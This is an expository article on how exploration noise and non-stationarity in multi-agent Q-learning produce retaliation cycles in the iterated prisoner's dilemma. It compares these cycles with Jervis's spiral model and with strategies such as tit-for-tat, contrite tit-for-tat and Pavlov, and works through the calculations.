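# Exploration noise and non-stationarity as sources of spurious retaliation cycles in multi-agent learning

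## Repeated dilemmas, learning agents and two explanations of conflict

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while interacting with one another. Each agent acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned high rewards. When the rewards put agents partly in conflict, two of them can fall into long runs of harming each other in turn. Observers tend to describe these runs in terms taken from human conflict, such as provocation, retaliation and mistrust.

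Those words may sometimes fit, but two ordinary features of learning can produce the same runs. Learning agents take some actions at random to find out what rewards they bring (exploration noise), and a random harmful action looks the same as a deliberate one. Each agent's environment also includes the other agents, whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn (non-stationarity). A researcher who sees a cycle of harm and reports a misunderstanding can therefore be wrong about its cause.

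### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test bed is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) use these payoffs in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*.

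In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. Defection earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Repetition changes the calculation because defecting in one round can lead the other player to stop cooperating in later rounds. Two players who take turns defecting on each other average 2.5 points each per round, half a point less than if they had both cooperated throughout, and two who always defect each get 2 points less per round.

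A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks the next move based on what has happened so far. The table shows four common strategies. The player's own last move comes first, so "CD" means the player cooperated and the other side defected.

| Strategy | Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the other side's last move | C | D | C | D |
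| Generous tit-for-tat | The same, but forgive a defection with some fixed probability | C | D, sometimes C | C | D, sometimes C |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, switch if it earned 1 or 0 | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until a defection, then defect for good | C | D | D | D |

All four strategies start by cooperating. This is only a convention for three of them, but grim trigger would never cooperate otherwise. Pavlov is the least intuitive of the four. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) credit its success in evolutionary simulations to two advantages over tit-for-tat: it can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits players who always cooperate.

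### How a learning agent chooses

Nobody programs a learning agent with one of these strategies. It starts with arbitrary estimates of what its actions are worth and revises them as it plays. A standard method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps one number for each action, the Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round it revises the number for the action it took:

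Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q − Q(a)]

Here r is the payoff just received, and max Q is the largest of the agent's current Q-values. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. It is often read as the chance that the game continues for another round. The learning rate α sets how far a single round can move the estimate.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 values cooperation at 25 and defection at 20. If it cooperates and its partner defects, its payoff is 0. The bracket is then 0 + 0.9 × 25 − 25 = −2.5, and the value of cooperation falls by a tenth of 2.5, to 24.75. If the partner had cooperated, the bracket would have been 3 + 22.5 − 25 = 0.5, and the value would have risen to 25.05. One defection by the partner therefore lowers the value of cooperation by about as much as five rounds of mutual cooperation raise it. The value of defection stays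 at 20 in both cases because the algorithm updates only the value of the action the agent played. Goll and colleagues show that earlier mathematical models of Q-learning got the dynamics wrong because they left this detail out.

An agent that never defects never learns what reward defection brings, so learning agents need to explore. Under the simplest method, the ε-greedy rule, the agent plays its greedy action (the one it currently values most) with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. When there are only two actions, half of the random picks land on the greedy action, so the agent departs from it with probability ε/2, as Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) explain in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. At ε = 0.1, that is one round in twenty. In a pair of such agents, at least one departs from its greedy action in almost one round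 in ten (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). If both agents currently favour cooperation, each of these departures is a defection caused by exploration, not by either agent's learned policy.

The other common method is Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the action's value and τ is the temperature. (Papers often write the temperature as T, which is easy to confuse with the payoff.) As *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) explains, an agent with a temperature near zero always acts greedily, and one with a very high temperature acts completely at random. The agent with values of 25 and 20 defects in about 0.7% of rounds at a temperature of 1, and in about 27% at a temperature of 5.

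The two exploration rules differ in how experience changes the agent's chance of defecting. Suppose the agent suffers the betrayal in the example and then, while exploring, defects on a partner that cooperates. Its values are now 24.75 for cooperation and about 20.73 for defection. Under Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, its chance of defecting has risen from 0.7% to 1.8%. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the chance stays at 5% until the value of defection overtakes the value of cooperation, then jumps to 95%.

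Many researchers reduce exploration over time until the agents effectively stop exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer keep both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant, on the grounds that algorithms in real use have to keep adapting. Their agents keep moving from one pair of strategies to another and never reach a final outcome, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure how much of the time the agents spend in cooperative pairs.

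### Agents with and without memory

The agent in the worked example is memoryless. It keeps two numbers, and its partner's last move can affect its next choice only by slightly changing one of them. It cannot play tit-for-tat or any other strategy in the table, because they all depend on what happened in the previous round.

Researchers give an agent memory by including the last joint action in its state, the information it uses to choose an action. There are four possible joint actions (CC, CD, DC and DD), so the agent keeps two Q-values for each, eight in all. The update works as before, except that the agent revises the value of the action it took in the state where it took it, and max Q is the highest value in the state that the round leads to. Meylahn and Schäfer use this design, and so does *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), with exploration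 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1.

An agent with this one-round memory has a greedy action in each of four states, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies and 256 possible pairs. Tit-for-tat, Pavlov and the version of grim trigger in the table are three of the sixteen. Generous tit-for-tat is not, because it deliberately randomizes. So a learner can arrive at a punishing strategy simply because its learned values happen to favour those actions. Not all of these strategies can last, however. Meylahn and Schäfer draw on earlier work showing that only three of the sixteen can form an equilibrium when both players use them, meaning that neither player gains by switching. Those three are permanent defection, grim trigger and Pavlov, so tit-for-tat is excluded.

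### Jervis's two models of conflict

The standard reference on conflict that arises from misread intentions is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which contrasts two accounts of how states end up fighting.

The spiral model starts with two states that want only to be safe. It rests on the security dilemma, which *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes as the fact that many of the measures a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. When one state arms as a precaution, the other sees a threat and arms in turn, and the first then sees its fears confirmed. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), lecture notes from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy, attributes the spiral to punishment that backfires. A state punishes its rival expecting better behaviour, gets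 worse behaviour, concludes that the punishment was too mild, and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can reach war this way, and firmness makes them escalate faster.

In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor. The other side makes concessions, hoping to satisfy it, but the aggressor takes them as weakness and demands more. When the conciliatory side decides to resist, the aggressor no longer believes its threats, goes too far and sets off a war. Firmness from the start would have prevented the war.

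The two models imply opposite policies, and which one is right depends on what the adversary wants. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) remarks that their supporters therefore disagree less about theory than about the intentions of particular states. He also calls the two models the World War I and World War II models, but adds that neither war fits its model well.

In the same article, Jervis warns that a spiral of hostile acts does not show that the spiral model explains it, and this warning applies directly to learning agents. Hostility between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. There were many misperceptions, but Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept it. In Jervis's view, the escalation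 mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. The two countries might have made much the same moves even if both had been perfectly informed.

### Why researchers turn to artificial agents

These cases are hard to tell apart in the historical record, for reasons Jervis lists. Scholars have to infer what leaders believed from confused evidence, some of which the leaders produced to mislead others. A state's real intentions may be impossible to establish even with every archive open. Scholars also study wars more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately states at peace perceive each other. And a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a leader judged a probability well, since a leader who thought war 90% likely was not necessarily wrong if no war came.

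Artificial agents ease several of these problems. An experimenter can run the same crisis many times, change one condition while holding the rest fixed, and record the information available to each agent. Recent experiments of this kind use large language models, which also write out reasons for their moves.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, put four such models into a repeated security dilemma in which each agent chooses between attacking and doing nothing. The agents rank the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma. The study covered 320 games. In the basic version, with two agents, 65% of games ended in an attack. The share rose to 81.3% with three agents and fell to 42.5% when two agents could exchange public messages. When the agents knew that the game would last ten periods, every game ended in an attack.

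These are clear effects of the situation on behaviour. They are weaker evidence about spirals, because Chupilkin's game ends at the first attack, which rules out retaliation. The basic games that ended in war had an average of 0.02 peaceful periods beforehand, so nearly all of those attacks came in the first period, before either agent had done anything the other could misread.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, comes closer to Jervis's question. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Before each move, a model had to assess its opponent and forecast the opponent's next action, so the experimenter could compare the forecast with what happened. Payne also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew about the accident. The opponent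 saw the action correctly but had to guess whether it was intended. Payne reports that the results support Jervis's work on misperception, among other classics of strategic theory.

Payne's design records what each side expected of the other before the outcome was known, which a test of the spiral model needs. A written rationale may accompany a decision without having caused it, and Payne treats the link between the two as something to investigate, but the record still provides a candidate belief to examine. Most experiments on learning agents record only moves and payoffs.

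Suppose such a log shows two agents, A and B, cooperating until A defects. B defects in the next round while A cooperates, A defects in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns. One possible explanation is a misperception spiral, in which A made a harmless slip, B took it for aggression, and each has since treated the other's response as proof of hostility. Two learners whose tables happen to encode tit-for-tat will also alternate after one exploratory move, because each copies the other. Memoryless learners whose values rise and fall together can produce stretches of alternation too. If both defect about half the time, independently of each other, a log of 1,000 rounds will contain around eight four-round stretches of perfect alternation by chance. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can also cycle when the game has no stable resting point.

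Exploration makes the difficulty general. Meylahn and Schäfer's analysis relies on the fact that exploring agents, from any starting point, have some chance of producing any finite sequence of moves, including one that looks as if it came from any given pair of strategies. An observer therefore cannot tell from the sequence alone what produced it. The learning processes just described also involve no beliefs that could be mistaken. A Q-learner's table holds two or eight numbers, each an estimate of the agent's own future reward, and none of them represents what the partner intends.

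## When a retaliation cycle counts as spurious

A researcher who calls a cycle of conflict spurious may mean that the agents do retaliate, each harming the other because the other harmed it, but that neither has misread anything. The researcher may instead mean that the agents do not retaliate at all, and that their harmful moves just happen to form a pattern that looks like retaliation. These claims are incompatible, so the researcher has to say which one the evidence supports.

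Economists who study pricing algorithms distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuinely collusive only if the threat of punishment sustains them, and spuriously collusive if the algorithms charge them merely because they have failed to discover that undercutting pays. By that standard, two tit-for-tat players who keep defecting on each other in turn are in a genuine conflict, because every defection is a punishment. But the conflict is a spurious example of misperception, because neither player has an opinion of the other that could be wrong.

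"Misperception" also has more than one meaning. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use it only for seeing the other side's actions imperfectly. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what it has seen or how far it trusts you. They point out that Jervis, despite the title of his 1976 book, wrote mostly about mistrust. In a misperception spiral in Jervis's sense, then, escalation continues mainly because each side wrongly believes the other is hostile.

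### Four questions to ask about a cycle

1. What triggered the first harmful act? The agent's policy may have prescribed it, the agent may have been exploring, or the act may have been harmless and the other side saw it wrongly.
2. Does the reply depend on that act? A defection is retaliation only if the agent would have cooperated had the other side cooperated.
3. Does the replying agent represent the other side's intentions? It needs some estimate of what the other side is like or is trying to do, and the estimate has to affect its choices. If it has one, is the estimate wrong?
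4. Does the pattern survive when learning stops? If the agents' policies produce the cycle, it can continue after the experimenter freezes them. If the cycle comes from constant updating, it will die out.

A cycle is spurious as retaliation if the replies do not depend on the acts they seem to answer. It is spurious as a misperception spiral if false beliefs about intentions do not help sustain it, either because the agents have no beliefs about intentions or because their beliefs are correct. Every cycle that is spurious as retaliation is also spurious as a misperception spiral, but not the reverse. What triggered a cycle does not determine whether it is spurious in either sense. Freezing the policies helps locate the cause, but a cycle that continues after freezing can still involve no misperception.

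None of this makes the harm less real. Alternating defections cost both players points, whatever the explanation turns out to be.

### Cycles without a false belief

When two tit-for-tat learners start alternating defections after one exploratory defection, the retaliation is real. Each reply depends on the act before it, and freezing the two policies would not end the alternation, because the policies produce it. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call such a run a long vendetta, though its length depends on how often the agents explore. The retaliation involves no misperception, because neither learner's table holds anything about the other's intentions.

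Two memoryless learners are harder to classify when their defection rates rise and fall in turn, so that a chart of the rates looks like provocation and response. Strictly speaking, each learner does react to the other. At a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann learner in the earlier example defects in 0.67% of rounds, and a single defection by its partner raises that to 0.86%. But nearly four in five of its defections in the next round would have happened anyway. By contrast, for a tit-for-tat player that departs from its policy in 5% of rounds, the partner's defection raises the chance of a defection from 5% to 95%, and only about one in nineteen of the resulting defections would have happened anyway.

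Under the ε-greedy rule, a memoryless learner whose two action values are almost equal can look just like a retaliator for one round, because a single betrayal can switch its greedy action to defection. Freezing the values distinguishes the two, since a memoryless learner then defects at a constant rate whatever its partner does, and any remaining alternation is coincidence. The learners do influence each other through their payoffs, which may well be why their defection rates rise and fall. But this is a slow adjustment to a changing partner, so it is wrong to describe each defection as a reply to the one before.

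In both cases the agents misperceive nothing, because they have no beliefs about each other. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe a conflict between firms whose beliefs about each other are correct. In their model, the members of a cartel cannot observe one another's output. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random shifts in demand that nobody observes directly. The firms restrict output to keep the price high, and they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, every firm switches to a higher "Cournot" output, the level at which no firm could raise its current profit by changing its own output alone. After a fixed number of periods, they all go back to restricting output.

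No firm in the model ever cheats, although to an outsider the sudden drop in price looks like a cartel breaking up because somebody did. Each firm can work out that the others have nothing to gain by overproducing, so it knows that a low price means weak demand. The firms fight the price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, overproducing would be profitable and the cartel would fall apart.

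Green and Porter illustrate this with weekly prices and numbers close to estimates for the American railroad cartel of the 1880s. In any normal week there is a 2.5% chance that weak demand triggers a price war, which lasts ten weeks. That makes about forty weeks of high prices for every ten of low ones, or roughly one price war a year. Ignoring discounting, each price war costs a firm about eight weeks' worth of the extra profit it gets from collusion (ten weeks, less the fifth of that time it would have spent in price wars anyway). Suppose overproducing for one week would double the risk of a price war to 5%. The expected cost of the added risk is 0.025 × 8, or a fifth of one week's extra profit, so a firm would overproduce only if it earned more than that by doing so.

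The firms follow a retaliatory rule, since overproduction by one of them would lower the price and make a price war more likely. But when a price war happens, there is nothing to retaliate for, and every firm correctly believes that the others have kept to the agreement. A cycle therefore counts as spurious only if the agents represent each other's intentions and get them wrong. The point carries over to learning agents, because Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that Q-learning algorithms in a similar market learn price wars that either cheating or weak demand can set off.

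### An agent with a model of its opponent

Now consider an agent that does keep an estimate of what its partner is like. It thinks the partner is either hostile or peaceful, and before they meet it puts the probability of hostility at 0.1. A hostile partner defects with probability 0.9. A peaceful partner means to cooperate but explores, and so defects with probability 0.05, like an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1. In the first round, the partner defects. By Bayes' rule,

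P(hostile | defection) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Suppose there are 1,000 partners, 100 hostile and 900 peaceful. In the first round, 90 of the hostile partners and 45 of the peaceful ones defect, so two thirds of the defectors are hostile. If this partner was exploring, the agent has moved toward a false conclusion, but it has reasoned correctly from ambiguous evidence.

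Suppose instead that the agent's model leaves out exploration and puts the chance that a peaceful partner defects at 0.001. The same defection now gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0009), or about 0.99. The arithmetic is still right, but the model understates peaceful defections by a factor of fifty, so the agent is nearly certain of something the evidence only makes likely. This is a misperception caused by the agent's failure to allow for exploration.

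The two agents also recover at different speeds. If the partner cooperates in the next round, the estimate of the agent that allows for exploration falls from 0.67 to 0.17. The other agent's estimate falls only to 0.91, and it takes three cooperative rounds in a row to return to about where it started. The partner may not cooperate for that long if the agent defects during those rounds and the partner retaliates.

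People who know about the noise seem to make some allowance for it. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most sessions, there was a known chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, subjects cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, versus 13–42% in comparable games without errors. This does not show what the subjects believed, because holding back after one defection was also a good way to earn money in the noisy games. *It's the thought that counts*, a related experiment, provides better evidence that people respond to intentions. More than two thirds of its subjects used strategies that ignored their partner's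 actual move, and most responded almost entirely to the intended one.

A program can also allow for noise. *Maintaining cooperation in noisy environments* describes DBS, which builds a model of the other player's regular behavior. When a move does not fit the model, DBS can often tell an accident from a real change by waiting a few rounds to see whether the behavior continues. The best version came third among 165 entrants in the noisy category of a 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition. DBS is a borderline case on the question of intentions, because it models the other player's behavior but not what that player wants. It could mistake an accident for a change of strategy without classifying the other player as hostile. The question of intentions is easy to answer for a Q-learner with eight numbers in its table, but much harder for a large neural network, because nobody may know what its internal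 values represent.

### Errors in acting and errors in seeing

Exploration is an example of an implementation error, in which the agent departs from its policy and the other side sees the action correctly. In a perception error, the agent follows its policy but the other side sees the action wrongly. Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, illustrate the difference with international conflicts. The United States said that it bombed the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war in 1999 because an outdated map led it to mistake the building for a Serbian target, which would be an implementation error. A perception error occurs if a government fighting rebels sees a big attack and wrongly concludes that a neighboring state is helping the rebels, when the neighbor knows that it has done nothing.

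Either kind of error is easily confused with misreading an intention. People in China could be right about what the bombs had hit and still doubt that it was an accident. The accidents in Payne's simulated nuclear crises were also implementation errors. An implementation error can therefore lead an agent to misread an intention, but only if the agent has some view about intentions.

The distinction matters because a strategy that recovers from one kind of error may not recover from the other. The clearest example is contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Each player keeps track of both players' "standing", which starts out good. Players who defect lose their good standing unless they were provoked, meaning that they were in good standing and the other player was not. Cooperating restores good standing. A contrite player cooperates unless provoked, so it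 punishes an unjustified defection but does not retaliate when punished for its own.

The table shows what happens to three kinds of pairs after a single error in round 2.

| Strategy of both players | Error in round 2 | Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | B defects by mistake | A | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| | | B | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | B defects by mistake | A | C | C | D | C | C | C |
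| | | B | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A sees B's cooperation as defection | A | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| | | B | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Pavlov | A sees B's cooperation as defection | A | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| | | B | C | C | C | D | C | C |

When B, a contrite player, defects by mistake, both players know that B is at fault. A punishes B in round 3 and keeps its good standing. B cooperates in that round, which restores B's standing, and does not retaliate because the punishment was deserved under the rules. Both cooperate from round 4 onward.

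When A misperceives B's move, the two no longer agree about who is at fault. A punishes B in round 3 for a defection that never happened. B knows that it cooperated, so it treats A's defection as unprovoked and punishes A in round 4. By then A considers B to be in good standing again, so it treats B's punishment as a new offense, and so on. As Herrera and Kydd show, each player considers itself innocent throughout and the other a repeat offender. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that the average payoff after the error is (T + S)/2, no better than when plain tit-for-tat players alternate defections.

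Pavlov recovers from the same error by round 5 because it keeps no record of blame for the players to disagree about, and one round of mutual defection sends both back to cooperation. This does not make it the better strategy overall. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied implementation errors and concluded that Pavlov was not robust, while contrite tit-for-tat was especially good at restoring cooperation with players that had adapted to noise. But in Herrera and Kydd's tournament, where each kind of error had a 10% chance of occurring, two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points a round against each other, compared with 5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection.

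In the usual experiments with learning agents, both agents see the moves actually played, so exploration causes only implementation errors unless the experimenter adds noise to what the agents observe. Contrition repairs these errors, but a Q-learner that remembers only the last joint action cannot learn to be contrite. When a contrite player has cooperated and its partner has defected, the player needs to cooperate next if the defection was a fair punishment and defect otherwise, but the learner has a single table entry for both situations.

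Contrite tit-for-tat also makes it harder to say what counts as a misperception. After the perception error, A's record of B's standing is false, which helps keep the conflict going. But that record is a belief about blame, and a player can blame its partner for an offense without thinking the partner is hostile. This is about as close as an agent can come to a misperception spiral without having any view of the other side's intentions.

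### Accidents that start real spirals

Conflicts that begin with exploration may not be spurious, because real spirals can begin with accidents too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014) shows how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. In the model, two groups deal with each other over many generations. Each group is either normal, and prefers peace if it expects peace, or bad, and always acts aggressively. A peaceful act appears aggressive with probability π. The model works the same way whether the other group misperceived the act or the acting group's leaders failed to carry out what they intended. Each generation sees only how the other group last seemed to treat it, and does not know how any conflict began.

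Suppose the initial probability that the other group is bad is 0.1, and π is 0.05. A generation that sees an aggressive act in the first period raises its estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.69. It responds aggressively, the other group draws a similar conclusion from that response, and two groups that both want peace are now in conflict. A researcher would be wrong to dismiss this conflict as noise just because an accident started it, since it is exactly the kind of conflict that the spiral model describes.

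The model also explains how such conflicts end. Once a conflict could have begun by accident in any of t periods, a generation that finds itself in one puts the probability that the other group is bad at

μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ))

where μ₀ is the initial probability of 0.1. As t grows, an accident somewhere in the past becomes more and more likely, so being in conflict says less and less about the other group. If a group is willing to risk a peaceful act once its estimate is down to 0.25, that happens in period 8. Making accidents ten times rarer does not help as much as one might expect. With π at 0.005, an aggressive act is stronger evidence of bad intentions, and the groups do not try peace again until period 81. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the long-run share of time spent in conflict does not shrink to zero even as accidents become extremely rare. A low exploration rate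 is therefore no proof that a conflict was not a real spiral.

The objection is right about triggers, but it does not apply to a definition based on what sustains the cycle. In their 2024 chapter, Acemoglu and Wolitzky vary what the players know about an accident. If both sides can see that a peaceful act came across as aggressive, two normal players eventually settle into lasting peace. If only the side that misperceived the act knows what it saw, and such errors are rare enough, one error in the first period can trap the players in permanent conflict. With the one-period memory of the 2014 model, conflict comes and goes in cycles. The accident is the same in all three versions, so it cannot explain why one ends in peace and another in permanent conflict.

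We can test what sustains a cycle by imagining that both sides are told the truth about how it started and what the other side wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's normal groups would stop fighting. Green and Porter's firms already know the truth and would continue their price war. Two tit-for-tat players would also continue, because tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move.

The agent that estimates its partner's hostility can enter a retaliation cycle that counts as spurious or one that does not. Suppose it defects whenever it thinks hostility is more likely than not, and its partner is a peaceful tit-for-tat player that defects once, in round 1, through exploration. The agent allows correctly for exploration, but its estimate still rises to 0.67, so it defects in round 2. The partner cooperates in round 2 because it is copying the agent's cooperation in round 1, and the estimate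 drops to 0.17. In round 3 the partner retaliates for the agent's defection in round 2.

If the agent takes its own provocation into account, this tells it almost nothing. A peaceful tit-for-tat player that has just been defected on will defect with probability 0.95, and a hostile one with probability 0.9. The estimate stays at about 0.17, the agent keeps cooperating, and the conflict is over by round 4. But suppose the agent overlooks its own part and treats every defection by a peaceful partner as a one-in-twenty accident. Even if nobody explores again, play then goes like this:

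| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Agent's move | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | D |
| Agent's estimate of hostility afterward | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The first seven rounds are indistinguishable from an echo between two tit-for-tat players. But the agent's suspicion grows slightly with each exchange, and after round 8 one cooperative move no longer lowers it enough to restore cooperation. Both sides defect permanently from round 9 on. Exploration started the conflict, and the agent allowed for exploration correctly, but its false belief now sustains the conflict. The partner has misread nothing, and a full misperception spiral would require it to make the same mistake about the agent.

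## Exploratory defections and the retaliation they set off

Two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for a long time without either having a model of the other. One exploratory defection starts the retaliation and only another exploratory move can end it, so the exploration rate determines how often these cycles occur and how long they last.

### How one slip becomes an echo

Suppose two agents have both learned tit-for-tat but keep exploring, so each plays the opposite of what tit-for-tat prescribes with probability e in each round. For an ε-greedy agent with two actions, e is ε/2, so ε = 0.1 gives e = 0.05. Tit-for-tat looks back only one round, so the probabilities for the next pair of moves depend only on the last pair. After CC, both players intend to cooperate. After CD (player A's move is listed first), each copies the other's last move, so they intend to play DC. The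 table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1−e)² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | e² |
| CD | e(1−e) | e² | (1−e)² | e(1−e) |
| DC | e(1−e) | (1−e)² | e² | e(1−e) |
| DD | e² | e(1−e) | e(1−e) | (1−e)² |

Every row and column of the transition matrix sums to 1, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Because every entry is positive, the chain converges to this distribution from any start. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. This holds for any e strictly between 0 and 1, however small. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, also found that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels.

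A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copies A's move in round 8, and so on back to the start. B's move in round 10 belongs to a second, separate chain. Each copy is wrong with probability e, whether the move being copied is C or D, so in the long run each chain spends half its time on each move. When one chain is on C and the other is on D, an echo appears in the log.

A lower error rate delays the damage but doesn't reduce it in the long run. If both players start by cooperating, the chance that a given player cooperates t rounds later is (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ)/2. At e = 0.05, that chance falls to 56% after 20 rounds. At e = 0.001, the players still average 2.90 points after 100 rounds but only 2.38 after 1,000. The problem may therefore not show up in a short experiment with little exploration.

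At e = 0.05, a spell of mutual cooperation lasts about 10 rounds on average (1/0.0975). It nearly always ends with a single slip, after which the players alternate defections for about as long (1/0.095, or 10.5 rounds). The next slip ends the alternation. Mutual cooperation resumes if the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, but if the player who was about to cooperate defects, both players defect for about ten rounds. In the long run, three rounds in four contain a defection, although a player slips in fewer than one round in ten. Only one defection in twenty is exploratory, and the other nineteen follow the tit-for-tat rule.

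These results assume that errors can turn C into D and D into C. If errors can only turn C into D, a chain of copies that reaches D stays there. At e = 0.05, mutual cooperation still lasts about ten rounds. The alternation then lasts about twenty, because only the player who intends to cooperate can make an error, and after that both players defect forever. The accidents in Payne's simulated nuclear crises were also one-way.

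Recovery from a slip also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied the turn-taking version of the game. In this version, two tit-for-tat players each copy the move just made, so a slip leads straight to mutual defection instead of alternating defections. Pavlov, which recovers quickly when moves are simultaneous, falls into a repeating six-turn cycle. Claims about how well a strategy recovers from errors therefore do not carry over from one version to the other.

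### Forgiveness and Pavlov

Molander's remedy is unconditional generosity, which can restore cooperation without inviting exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with some probability q. A higher q ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but if q is too high, defecting against the strategy becomes profitable.

A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the other player punishes it with probability 1 − q, and it then loses 3 points. The defection brings no net gain if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, which requires q to be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects earns 1 + 4q per round on average, which is no better than 3 if q is at most 1/2. The highest forgiveness rate that gives neither partner a reason to defect is therefore 1/3. This calculation ignores errors and counts future points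 in full. A partner with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later loss at 2.7 points, which lowers the limit to about 0.26.

Forgiving a third of defections greatly shortens echoes. With e = 0.05, a chain of copies that has switched to D stays there for just under three rounds on average, compared with twenty under plain tit-for-tat.

Pavlov recovers without randomness. If B slips, A switches to defection while B defects again. After that round of mutual defection, both return to cooperation, two rounds after the slip. The table compares four strategies when both players use the same one and e = 0.05.

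| Strategy of both players | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 76.6% | 21.9% | 1.6% | 2.86 |
| Pavlov | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.78 |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% | 1.19 |

Two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.95, so generous tit-for-tat loses very little. Pavlov players cooperate more often than generous ones but earn slightly less, because they follow each slip with a round of mutual defection. Grim trigger does barely better than permanent defection. The one-round version used here cooperates again only if both players explore in the same round, which has a 1-in-400 chance. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that a little exploration sets off grim trigger just as noise does. In the second of his computer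 tournaments, grim trigger came 52nd out of 62, the worst result of any strategy that never defects first.

The table makes Pavlov look better than it is, because a strategy also has to play against strategies unlike itself. Against a permanent defector, Pavlov cooperates every other round and averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages 3. In computer tournaments with noise, generous strategies, which cooperated more than their partners did, have generally been quite effective, and plain tit-for-tat has done poorly. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise.

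### What learning agents learn to punish

Whether exploration causes long echoes depends on which of these strategies the learning process produces. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learners with a one-round memory can move from permanent defection to Pavlov. The result is for strict self-play, in which both players act from a single shared Q-table.

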